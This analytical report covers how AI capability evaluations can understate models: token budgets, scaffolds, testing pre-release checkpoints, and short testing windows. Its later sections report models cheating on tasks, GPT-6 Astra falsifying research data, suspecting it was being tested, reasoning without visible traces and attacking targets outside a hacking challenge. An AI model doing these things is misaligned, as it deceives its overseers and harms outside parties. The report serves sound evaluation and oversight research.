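The two software tests gained little from a larger budget because testers already allow a lot of tokens on them. Scores on these tests rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens, according to AISI's summary of the same research, so a developer who capped a software test at 1 million tokens would miss that gain. The mathematics figure is much less certain because it comes from only twelve problems and the spread around the average was almost as large as the gain.

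Submitting more answers raised scores on every benchmark, but part of the gain depended on knowing which answers were right. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. Even the lower figure is generous, because the researchers scored each run by its best answer, whether or not the model could have identified it. When they counted only the first or last answer, solve rates fell on most benchmarks, especially on the clinical questions.

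Extra attempts therefore help users most when they can recognise a success, as hackers usually can. Ten conflicting answers about how to treat a patient are much less useful, even if one is excellent, because the user may not be able to tell which one it is.

McFadyen and colleagues also drew on AISI's hacking data. All ten models tested on 71 short hacking challenges were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. Across the benchmarks, newer models mostly did better at large budgets because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently, though their token savings were uneven. Newer models gained less than older ones from splitting the budget into shorter runs. On FrontierMath, three of the newest did worse with ten short runs than with one long run.

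### Scaffolds

METR uses general-purpose scaffolds, so critics suspected that it was underestimating what models could do in Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell with their own models and have put a great deal of work into. METR (2026) checked by measuring time horizons with both agents. It compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, a bare loop of acting and looking at the result. It also compared GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, METR's more complicated scaffold, which has copies of the model propose and rate each action.

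METR found no significant difference between Claude Code and ReAct, or between Codex and Triframe. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of resamples of the data, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the result. The commercial agents are designed for a person to check in on their work, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, though no user was present. METR thinks some extra prompting might have improved both agents moderately.

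*AgencyBench* (2026) reports a very different result for the same Claude model. On ten scenarios, Opus 4.5 scored 20.5% higher in Anthropic's own agent software than in the benchmark's general scaffold. Two open models, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, also scored 10.6% and 8.6% higher in Anthropic's software. Both results can be right, because each compares two particular scaffolds on particular tasks. METR had spent years working on its own scaffolds, so switching to Anthropic's may have helped less. I would also put more weight on METR's result because it used many more tasks.

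Other comparisons mostly fall between these two. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports that changing the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, by Vats and Golev, compared three open-source scaffolds by running two recent coding models in each on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates differed by at most 8 points, and only the largest difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. However, the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A scaffold that uses many tokens could therefore do almost as well as the others when tokens are plentiful but fail more tasks on a tight token budget.

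Gundlach, Brown and colleagues studied a wider range of tasks, using a public leaderboard of 18 models tested in several scaffolds on programming, web browsing and science. In the most extreme cases, moving from a general scaffold to a specialised one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. On one test of everyday research questions, the same switch helped some models and hurt others, so a tester who picks the scaffold that suited the last model may under-elicit the next one.

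Comparing scaffolds can also exaggerate how much capability weak elicitation hides. *ReCreate* (2026) reports results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in five scaffolds on 300 software faults. The best scaffold fixed 147 and all five together fixed 184, so the best one missed 37 that the model could evidently fix. But using five scaffolds also gave the model five attempts, and running the best scaffold five times would probably have fixed some of the 37 too. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of varying the scaffold from the effect of extra attempts.

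Current models probably gain less than older ones from elaborate scaffolds and more from longer runs. Models now learn in training much of what scaffolds used to supply, such as planning and choosing tools. Epoch AI finds that scaffolds matter most for weaker models, and McFadyen and colleagues got large gains from recent models with a very simple scaffold. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 appeared to do better in the bare ReAct loop than in Triframe, although GPT-5 did better in Triframe.

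The evidence for a decline is still thin. METR's added work on GPT-4 also brought no significant gain in 2024, so its null result in 2026 is not a change. Gundlach and colleagues say their data cannot show a trend over time, and they expect scaffolds to stay important or become more so. One reason is that a company can train a model inside its own scaffold, and the model may then do worse in others. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) found that one small change to an agent raised its average scores on two sets of unfamiliar puzzles but made little difference on command-line tasks. The puzzle gains suggest that a capable model doesn't come up with every useful procedure on its own.

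Some losses come from technical faults. Epoch AI ran an open OpenAI model through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many cloud providers. One provider did not receive the reasoning effort setting correctly, so the model scored the same at all three effort levels. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service test between its own programming interface and the standard one. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page moved to a new version with a better scaffold, better test environments and higher token limits, and scores improved significantly. Epoch changed all three at once, so how much each contributed is unknown.

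### What academic papers leave out

Developers and governments also read academic studies of what AI can do, and these often test weaker models with fewer tools. *Frontier Lag* compared the models in 18,574 papers, published between 2022 and early 2026, with the best model publicly available when each paper's tests were run. It used Epoch AI's index of general capability. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

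Most papers don't give their test dates, so the audit estimated them. Among the 746 papers that did give a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The direction of the result seems secure, but its size depends a lot on those estimates.

Readers often can't tell how hard researchers tried to get the best performance from a model. Of the papers on reasoning models that were read in full for the audit, 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on or off, compared with 2.2% of abstracts. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. The audit also illustrates how small losses might add up. If nine aspects of a test each kept 90% of a model's performance, and their effects were independent, only 39% would remain. Real effects are not independent, and the audit did not rerun any study with a better model or better settings, so it can't show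 how many conclusions would change. It is still a reason not to use an academic finding that "AI cannot do this" to support clearing a model.

### From a laboratory gap to a threshold decision

A developer can't correct a model's score by adding a typical elicitation gap from this research, because the size of each gap depends on how weak the starting point was. OpenAI's post-training added 26 points to GPT-4 on METR's tasks, but a team that tests a fully trained model already has that gain. To clear the model, the team needs to know how much capability its own methods still miss. Effort also varies widely between teams. METR spent about one working day on elicitation for each of six DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025, and listed this among the limitations of its results.

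The gap also depends on the kind of work. AISI finds that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own progress, for example by running code or testing an exploit, so a small token budget is a serious weakness in a cybersecurity test. The experiments here offer less guidance for biology. In the closest test, which used clinical questions, models gained almost nothing from longer runs, but they had no tools. Longer runs might also add little when a model plans laboratory work, since nobody can check the plan until somebody carries it out. They might help more, as they do in hacking, when a model designs a protein using software that scores each attempt.

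A developer can learn more from a curve of scores against budget than from a single score. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the developer has no basis for treating the final score as a ceiling. If the curve is flat, a larger budget with the same setup won't help, but a different scaffold or fine-tuning still might. McFadyen and colleagues make this point about their own flat results. METR (2026) has proposed a measure based on such a curve, the expenditure horizon, defined as the amount of money at which an AI agent and human workers make equal progress on a task.

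Someone still has to decide which point on the curve to judge the model by. A threshold about help to novices might call for a budget of tens or hundreds of dollars per attempt, while one about well-funded groups would call for far more. The choice affects absolute scores, which thresholds usually depend on. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds, in which changing the scaffold made absolute scores harder to predict but left the ranking of agents stable.

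Benchmark gains are also hard to translate into danger. None of these experiments measured whether a novice could build a weapon or whether a model could break into a particular hospital, and a 12-point gain in advanced mathematics has no obvious bearing on either. If a larger budget raised a model's success rate on hacking tasks from 5% to 30%, its developer would still have to work out what those tasks imply about real attacks, but could no longer cite the 5% as a reason to clear the model.

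## What happens when the tested checkpoint is not the released model?

Better scaffolds and longer runs can only bring out what the tested checkpoint can do. If the developer keeps training and releases a later checkpoint, even a careful test may underestimate the released model. The best-known dispute about this gap began in December 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering.

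### The o1 system card

OpenAI had already released a trial version, o1-preview, in September. When it released the full o1, it published a system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests. The model listed as o1 did no better than o1-preview in many of those tests, and did worse in some. Dylan Patel, an industry analyst, suspected that OpenAI had compressed the model too far or cut its thinking time.

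An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the company had not run some of the benchmarks on the release version. Roon said it had run its dangerous-capability tests on an earlier checkpoint that "does not follow instructions as well", and that the real o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way". When someone asked why OpenAI didn't test the current version and revise the card, Roon answered that rapid progress meant the company had to write more of these cards than before, and that the tests were there to certify that models aren't dangerous, not to show off what they can do. That is a poor reason to use a weaker checkpoint. Understating a model's abilities is worse in a safety test than in an advertisement, because the company may then release something dangerous.

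In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted this exchange and called the episode unacceptable. OpenAI had tested a model substantially weaker than the one it released, labelled the results "o1", and published them alongside the release without a warning. On December 11 Mowshowitz asked the company which results described o1 or o1 pro, a more powerful version released at the same time, and two days later he had received no substantive reply.

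Mowshowitz drafted his review before he learned about the checkpoint. In the draft, he blamed the flat scores on bad testing methods and wrote "I do not believe you" about the autonomy results. So an experienced reader could see that the scores were too low but couldn't tell from the card whether the cause was an early checkpoint or weak elicitation.

An early checkpoint and weak elicitation may both have contributed to o1's weak results in OpenAI's own tests. METR got much more impressive results. With a scaffold that METR had adapted to the model, o1 performed about as well as people who had two hours per task. Mowshowitz therefore assumed that METR had tested the final o1, but METR, like OpenAI, had tested an earlier checkpoint. If an unfinished o1 could do that well, the checkpoint alone probably doesn't explain its weak results in OpenAI's tests of similar skills, though METR and OpenAI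 may not have used the same checkpoint.

The American and British AI safety institutes also tested o1 before release, and their report supports Roon's account of what was wrong with the early version. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) found that it had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. They adjusted their prompts, added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, and warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher on many of the tests. The early version still solved 45% of the Cybench hacking challenges in ten attempts, while the best older model solved 35%. On the UK institute's easier hacking tasks, it solved 79% and the best older model solved 90%. Readers could easily mistake which model these figures describe, because the institutes call it a pre-deployment version in one place and "a version of o1 released on Dec 5, 2024" in another.

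OpenAI later named the checkpoints in the o1 system card. It had run the dangerous-capability tests and the external red-teaming, in which outsiders try to provoke harmful answers, on a near-final checkpoint. Most of the other safety tests used the version released on December 5. OpenAI said that the two versions had the same base model and that the changes were incremental, making the release version better at following formats and instructions. It concluded that the earlier results still applied.

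### Can better instruction following move a score across a threshold?

OpenAI's argument may hold for thresholds that depend only on knowledge, because a model doesn't learn virology by getting better at following instructions. But thresholds for hacking and autonomy concern what a model can do over many steps with tools, and a model that keeps breaking the rules of its scaffold will fail tasks it has the skill to complete.

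The effect can be large. Suppose a checkpoint has the skill to complete 60% of a set of tasks, each task takes 60 tool calls, and a single badly formatted call ruins the attempt. If 1% of calls are badly formatted, an attempt avoids any formatting error with probability 0.99^60, or about 55%, and the model scores 33%. If further training cuts the error rate to 0.2%, that probability rises to 89% and the score to 53%. With a threshold of 50%, this modest improvement in formatting would move the model from well below the threshold to above it. Real agents can recover from many bad calls, especially if testers help them as the two institutes did, so the true effect should usually be smaller.

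OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* (2025) describes a test in which the reasoning model tries to reproduce code changes made by OpenAI's engineers. The test is meant to track how close models are to automating a research engineer's job. The model scored 0%, which OpenAI suspected was due to poor instruction following and confusion about the tool format. It kept calling a tool that did not exist, despite constant correction.

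That zero helped clear o3-mini of a High rating for autonomy. OpenAI rated it Medium because it did badly on tests of real-world AI research, including this one. Better instruction following would probably have raised the score, though nobody knows by how much. Results on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, also supported the rating. With ten attempts, o1-preview won at least a bronze medal in 37% of the competitions, and o3-mini was more than 10 points behind.

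The same card shows how much a model's tool setup can affect its score. On SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, o3-mini scored 39% in a public scaffold called Agentless and 61% in OpenAI's internal scaffold, which let it edit and debug files repeatedly. If OpenAI had used only Agentless, o3-mini would have looked weaker on this test than the older o1, which had scored 48% in that scaffold and was rated Low for autonomy. Instead, OpenAI rated o3-mini Medium, the first time it had given any model that rating for autonomy, and gave its SWE-bench performance as the reason. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) likewise describes the ability to complete software tasks unaided as a key component of the Medium level.

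This comparison doesn't isolate instruction following, because the scaffold, the scoring method and the checkpoint all differed. It does show that a model can cross a rating boundary without any large change to its underlying abilities. The 61% came from a checkpoint before the final one, but this didn't undermine the result, because a score above a threshold remains good evidence as long as the released model is at least as capable. Later training can, however, raise a model above a threshold that it missed when tested.

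Multiple-choice tests should depend less on formatting, but even their scores can change late in training. The blog Planned Obsolescence pointed this out about o1-preview in October 2024, two months before the o1 dispute. Most of the biology scores in the model's system card came from a near-final version. On ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the near-final version scored 74.5% and the final one 81%. Human experts with access to Google scored about 79%, so the last part of training moved the model from below the experts to slightly above them. OpenAI did not publish the experts' score for comparison, but it now bases several of its biology thresholds on how well experts do.

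A gap of 6.5 points on one test is weak evidence, though. OpenAI later built a harder test from 108 ProtocolQA questions. If o1-preview also answered 108, the gap is about seven questions, which could easily be luck. OpenAI described the late improvements as slight. On a second test, about unwritten laboratory know-how, the near-final version scored 69.1%, and OpenAI published neither a final score nor an expert baseline.

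OpenAI's argument can hold when a model is far below a threshold, but it is weak near one, and weakest for tests with tools. OpenAI never published results from the same dangerous-capability test for both o1 checkpoints, so the size of the gap between them is unknown. Mowshowitz thought o1 might have deserved a Medium rating in more areas, but he would have been surprised by a High rating. Under OpenAI's rules at the time, only a High rating would have blocked the release, so more Medium ratings would not have stopped it.

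### The Financial Times report and OpenAI's replies

Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarised a Financial Times report of April 11, 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months, but some people testing OpenAI's new o3 model had less than a week. One of them called the process "a recipe for disaster".

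The report also said that OpenAI was testing the wrong versions of its models. A former member of its technical staff called it "bad practice" to release a model that differs from the one evaluated, as quoted in Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*. OpenAI had also promised to test versions of its models with further training on specialised data, to see what a capable attacker might achieve, but according to the Financial Times it had done this only with older, less capable models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised the company for making such a demanding commitment, but said the public deserved to know if it wasn't keeping it.

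OpenAI rejected the overall picture. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports its answers:

- The checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the final models.
- Automation had made testing faster.
- No standard required fine-tuning, and OpenAI followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When Obsolete, a publication about the AI industry, asked about the story the following week, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's newly updated Preparedness Framework.

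Many outlets repeated these allegations, but they all relied on the same article and its mostly unnamed sources, so the amount of coverage doesn't make them more likely to be true. OpenAI's own documents are better evidence, and they confirm that it had tested earlier checkpoints of o1-preview, o1 and o3-mini. OpenAI did not deny the practice. It is harder to judge whether the checkpoints were "nearly identical" to the released models. OpenAI could have settled this by publishing both versions' scores on the same tests, but it did so only occasionally.

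The o3-mini card partly supports the allegation about fine-tuning. OpenAI says it used custom training where relevant, and it did train a helpful-only version of o3-mini. But the results for a set of automated biology tasks include only one customised model, GPT-4o, which was then eight months old. The customised GPT-4o was also the only model to complete a task involving AlphaFold, software that predicts protein shapes. It succeeded in one of ten attempts, while every newer model failed all ten. One success is weak evidence, but it suggests that fine-tuning can bring out an ability in an older model that a stronger model doesn't show without fine-tuning.

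After OpenAI revised its framework, Adler said in late April that the company had backed off its commitment to test fine-tuned versions and should say so more clearly, according to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*. He accepted that people could reasonably disagree about whether such tests are necessary, and thought it was better to drop a commitment than to keep it without following it. In an earlier essay, *AI companies should be safety testing the most capable versions of their models*, he had noted that OpenAI was the only leading company to have made that commitment.

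### What system cards disclose about the tested version

Since the o1 dispute, developers have often stated which version they tested, but some cards are much less specific than others. The table covers the o3-mini card, OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026), which describes a new version of a model already in use.

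| Model | Versions used in dangerous-capability tests | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, January 2025 | Release version for most tests, a near-final checkpoint for two persuasion tests, and a non-final one for the 61% coding score | OpenAI does not describe how the non-final checkpoint differed |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Checkpoints during training, then a final round of automated tests on the release version | METR had only an earlier checkpoint |
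| Grok 4 Fast, September 2025 | A near-final checkpoint for every test | xAI does not describe what changed before release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, August 2026 | The updated models in biology, near-final checkpoints in cybersecurity | OpenAI did not run its self-improvement tests |

Of these, the procedure for GPT-4.5 is the most convincing. Tests during training can give a developer early warning, and a final round can detect abilities the model gained afterwards. The final round covered only the automated tests, so it could not replace work that needs human experts. The stakes were also fairly low, because GPT-4.5 did worse than o1 and o3-mini on most of the dangerous-capability tests. Anthropic has done something similar with some of its Claude models, testing several snapshots and then the final candidate. This also helps when a model loses some ability late in training, because the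 developer can use the highest score from any version.

There are good reasons to test early checkpoints as well as the final one. METR argued in the GPT-4.5 card that outsiders can give only limited assurances by testing a model after training has finished, and that tests during development may also be important. A developer also has to protect a dangerous model before releasing it. Almost four weeks before launch, OpenAI found that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* reports that the measures to secure the model's development included encrypting checkpoints. The critics object when developers test an early version and then rely on the result for a later one.

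Grok 4 Fast is harder to assess. xAI concluded that it remained less capable than the larger Grok 4 in areas such as biology and hacking, but the card does not print Grok 4's scores for comparison. Readers therefore can't tell whether a small gain before release would have mattered. The near-final checkpoint scored 39.0% on BioLP-Bench, which asks about laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3-mini card gives 38.4% as the level of human experts on that test. If xAI had used expert performance as a threshold, there would have been no margin for error.

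Outside evaluators depend on the developer to tell them what they are testing. In April 2026, SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5, with OpenAI's biology filters turned off. The model scored above all the human experts on SecureBio's knowledge tests. Testing early checkpoints mattered little here, because any later improvement could only have strengthened that finding. For the next model, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes access to several checkpoints and gives results for one "that was stated to be the representative launch candidate". METR did not have to rely on such a statement because it had access to the same model's final checkpoint, although cheating made its results difficult to interpret. SecureBio was again working with a changing model by the autumn, when OpenAI replaced the variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio was testing.

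Two products can also differ when the underlying model is the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with a setting that runs more computation in parallel. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for Pro's, and tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could affect the risk. This is more than Mowshowitz could find out about o1 pro in 2024. The two versions scored similarly on two biological design tests. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 16.5% at designing DNA sequences and GPT-5.5 scored 13.8%, both far below the 90% threshold, and both scored close to zero on a protein-binding test. These results don't show that the setting matters as little for hacking, where extra computation has often helped a lot.

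The same reasoning can cover a model with additional training. In June 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with further training for biological research, to selected organisations. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives no new results for capabilities outside biology, on the grounds that these capabilities are comparable to those of GPT-5.5. That is plausible for a model with specialised training, and restricted access lowers the risk of misuse, but outsiders cannot check the comparison without published scores.

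### When the model changes after release

Developers keep changing their models after launch, so even a test of the exact release version can go out of date. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant, which was then the standard model in ChatGPT, in May and June 2026. On deliberately difficult prompts about self-harm, the share of acceptable answers rose from 84.4% at launch to 87.5% and then 93.7%. On prompts about gore, it rose from 60.4% to 82.7%. These figures measure safeguards, though, rather than dangerous capabilities.

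A model can also gain abilities when the developer connects it to new tools. At launch, users could not connect o1-preview to specialised biology software. OpenAI planned to allow this, but Planned Obsolescence noted that the company had not indicated it would repeat its tests first. The effect of such tools is hard to predict. When the US institute gave o1-preview and other models DNA software and similar tools, the models did better on one biology task but showed no clear gain on a test about copying and combining DNA.

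OpenAI does not run a full set of tests for every new model or update. It released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report. When CyberScoop asked about this, a spokesperson pointed to a passage in the framework about deployments that have "a plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. Repeating every test after a trivial change would be wasteful, but skipping tests means OpenAI has to judge whether a model might have become more dangerous before it has the test results that would best show this.

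On August 6, 2026, for example, OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT but kept the July versions in two other products, Codex and ChatGPT Work. Two different models called GPT-5.6 Sol were therefore available at the same time, so a score for "GPT-5.6 Sol" is ambiguous unless it specifies the July or August version. OpenAI kept the July ratings for both updated models (High in biology and cybersecurity, below High in AI self-improvement) but repeated only some of the tests behind those ratings.

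The biology tests were the most complete. OpenAI ran all four tests for the High threshold, and each model passed the warning level on three. It then ran two of its three tests for Critical. On protein binding, August's Sol scored 5.3% and July's scored 7.6%, against a threshold of 30%. On DNA design, August's scored 12.6% and July's scored 13.7%, against a threshold of 90%. So a later version does not always score higher, although differences this small may be noise.

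OpenAI skipped the third test, on variants of a virus shell. It uses a majority rule, and the other two results were already below their thresholds, so the third couldn't change the outcome. That reasoning is valid under the rule, but the July version had come closest to its threshold on this test, so OpenAI gave up its best chance of noticing a change in biological design ability. A score above that threshold would not have made the model Critical, but it would have been useful to know.

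In cybersecurity, OpenAI again tested near-final checkpoints, which it called representative of the final models. It said it had introduced no new training "designed to advance cyber capabilities" between those checkpoints and the launch. This assurance is more specific than the one it gave for o1 but has a similar weakness, because training for another purpose, such as more reliable tool use, might also improve a model's hacking ability. The updated models already counted as High, so the open question was whether either had reached Critical. OpenAI lists a test for that threshold called VulnLMP, in which a model looks for flaws in widely used software and tries to exploit them. The card gives no VulnLMP score for the new versions. Instead, it cites the similarity between their measured capabilities and those of the July models, which OpenAI had found to be below Critical.

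The scores it does report give little reason to suspect a large jump. August's Sol succeeded in ten of the twelve simulated network attacks that have a recorded result, and one of its two failures was on a scenario the older GPT-5.5 had passed. It scored 97% on a set of hacking puzzles, so close to the maximum that the test can no longer detect much improvement.

OpenAI ran no self-improvement tests on the August versions. It reasoned that the new Sol was about as capable as the July version across "several intelligence evaluations", which it does not name, and that the July version had been below the High threshold. General tests can reveal a broad increase in ability but are less likely to detect a narrower one, such as an improvement in finding bugs in research experiments, which is among the skills OpenAI tests for this threshold. The comparison also carries over any mistake in the July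 clearance. METR had been unable to get a robust measurement of the July model's abilities on long software tasks, and there were no new self-improvement results in August to help resolve that question.

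## How long do testers get, and what do short windows cost?

Testers who have the right version of a model may still have it for only a few days. Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the access periods that developers and outside evaluators have made public. Most entries quote a developer's system card or an evaluator's report. Chen drafted the list with Claude Opus 4.6, spot-checked and corrected it, and tells readers who need verified figures to check the original documents.

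The table uses Chen's figures up to GPT-5.5 and those of OpenAI, METR and SecureBio after that. The period for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max matches METR's own log. A dash means the source gives no version. US CAISI succeeded the American AI safety institute.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Documented period | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | – |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint |
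| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work | – |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | – |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | First checkpoint arrived four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Under a week | Early snapshot (UK AISI) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Early checkpoint, then the final one |
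| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US CAISI | One week | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US CAISI | One week | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Not stated, under 12 days | Two checkpoints |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints |
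| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | METR | Not stated | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | Near-final version |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK AISI | Not stated, "limited" | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | 18 days from first access to final report | A variant that OpenAI replaced during testing |

These periods don't all measure the same thing. OpenAI and METR give different lengths for the same work on o3, perhaps because one counted days of access and the other the whole project. US CAISI's week with Claude Opus 4.5 included at least two or three days of red-teaming, so the hands-on testing may have been much shorter than the window. Even the three weeks METR spent on GPT-5 were shorter than the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice calls appropriate for most systemic risks.

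The testing periods in the list rose and fell rather than declining steadily. METR's periods with OpenAI's models grew from six days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5, then dropped to two weeks. UK AISI had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic described as "fairly short notice", then eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. The Financial Times's comparison of o3 with GPT-4's six months of testing rests on weak evidence. According to Chen, the GPT-4 system card gives the date when OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, about seven months before launch, but not how long any of them had the model. Chen could list only models with disclosed access periods, and these models may not be typical.

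### What testers do with the time

METR had about two weeks to evaluate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, but learned of a possible bug about halfway through. METR received an early checkpoint on November 4 and a second one on November 7. On November 11 OpenAI told METR that the second was the final checkpoint. The next day OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected it and said that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR collected its results after this warning, except those that the report says came from an early checkpoint. This left two days to get new results before METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14, and a week before it published the full report on November 19.

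The earlier days were still useful because METR could check its tests for faults while it waited for the final model. It read many of the early checkpoint's failed runs and found seven problematic tasks. Some required tools the agent lacked, and others had ambiguous instructions. Leaving these tasks out raised the final model's 50% time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

That increase is probably too large. METR calls its procedure "highly biased" because it read only failed runs, so it could find faults that had lowered the score but was unlikely to find ones that had raised it. Removing the same seven tasks also raised GPT-5's time horizon by about 28%, so the faults had not distorted the comparison between the two models.

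In a separate check for cheating, an automated monitor read 385 runs and flagged 27. METR's staff confirmed that 14 of those were cheating and counted them as failures. METR also tried two other scaffolds, OpenAI's Codex and a simple one that condenses earlier work as a run gets long. Both seemed to do worse than METR's own scaffold, but METR could not run them on exactly the same tasks, so it never completed a direct comparison. It also gave the model two software projects that would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, and scored the results by hand. The model failed both in every attempt.

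Improving a test takes several rounds. Testers run the tasks, read the transcripts, fix what they can and run the tasks again. The hypothetical model from earlier succeeds on 30% of tasks and fails another 49% for reasons that testers could fix. Suppose each round takes two days and turns a third of the remaining fixable failures into successes. In three days, testers can complete one round and will measure a 46% success rate, while in six days they can complete three rounds and will measure 64%. If the threshold is 50%, only the team with three days clears the model. Real rounds are less regular, and a new checkpoint can bring new faults that undo some of the progress.

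### When the time runs out

METR got access to OpenAI's o1-mini on August 28, 2024 and to o1-preview on September 3, and finished testing both on September 9. It found that neither model was more capable than the best public model it had evaluated. But it could not confidently put an upper bound on their capabilities, because the models reasoned and planned well, a small amount of work on the scaffold had substantially raised their performance, and a large share of the remaining failures looked fixable.

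METR had a similar problem later that year with an early checkpoint of the full o1. It judged that about 70% of the failures were likely spurious, caused by something like a broken tool rather than a limit of the model's ability. Fixing those faults would not necessarily have let o1 complete 70% of the tasks it failed, because an agent stopped by a broken tool at the fifth step may have failed at a later step anyway. METR would have had to fix the faults and rerun the tasks to find out how many of the failures were only technical.

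METR had at least twice as long to test o3 as it had with o1-preview, although it also had to cover o4-mini. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's report, in which METR still calls the time relatively short and says it used only simple scaffolds. METR expected that more elicitation effort could raise the scores. OpenAI had concluded that neither model reached the High threshold in any category. METR's remarks don't show that this conclusion was wrong, but they weaken the support that METR's scores can give it.

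Testers in a hurry can also reuse a scaffold built for another model. METR tested GPT-4.5 with a scaffold it had optimised for o1, and estimated a time horizon between those of GPT-4o and o1. Unlike o1, GPT-4.5 doesn't reason at length before it answers, so the scaffold may not have suited it as well.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people or sabotage their work, decided not to provide a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Chen, Apollo received one checkpoint on January 24, 2026 and another on January 26, and Anthropic launched the model on February 5. Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest, and it expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop. Its decision meant that the public didn't get whatever information a partial assessment might have provided, but also that nobody could cite a hurried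 result from Apollo as reassurance.

Apollo published results for GPT-6 Astra in September, after three days of testing. OpenAI reports that in one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. With so many runs, chance can explain very little of the difference. But in 41% and 51% of samples at the two highest reasoning settings, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere. Apollo concluded that, with this much awareness and so little time, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. Apollo would probably have needed time to build tests that Astra was less likely to recognise, since another 10,000 runs of the same task would not have helped much.

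UK AISI also ran out of time with Astra. It completed four tests of how well people could monitor the model's reasoning, and none had the model act as an agent. In one, Astra had to solve mathematics problems without writing down any reasoning. Its 50% time horizon was 31 minutes, compared with less than 4 minutes for Sol, although contamination may have inflated the figure. The unfinished agent tests would have shown more clearly whether a model with this ability could evade monitoring in practice.

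In separate tests, UK AISI gave Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges in which the internet appeared to be available by accident. Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the challenge, for example by trying to get malicious code into an open-source project. It did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated. When OpenAI published the results, UK AISI was still investigating how much this had affected Astra's behaviour.

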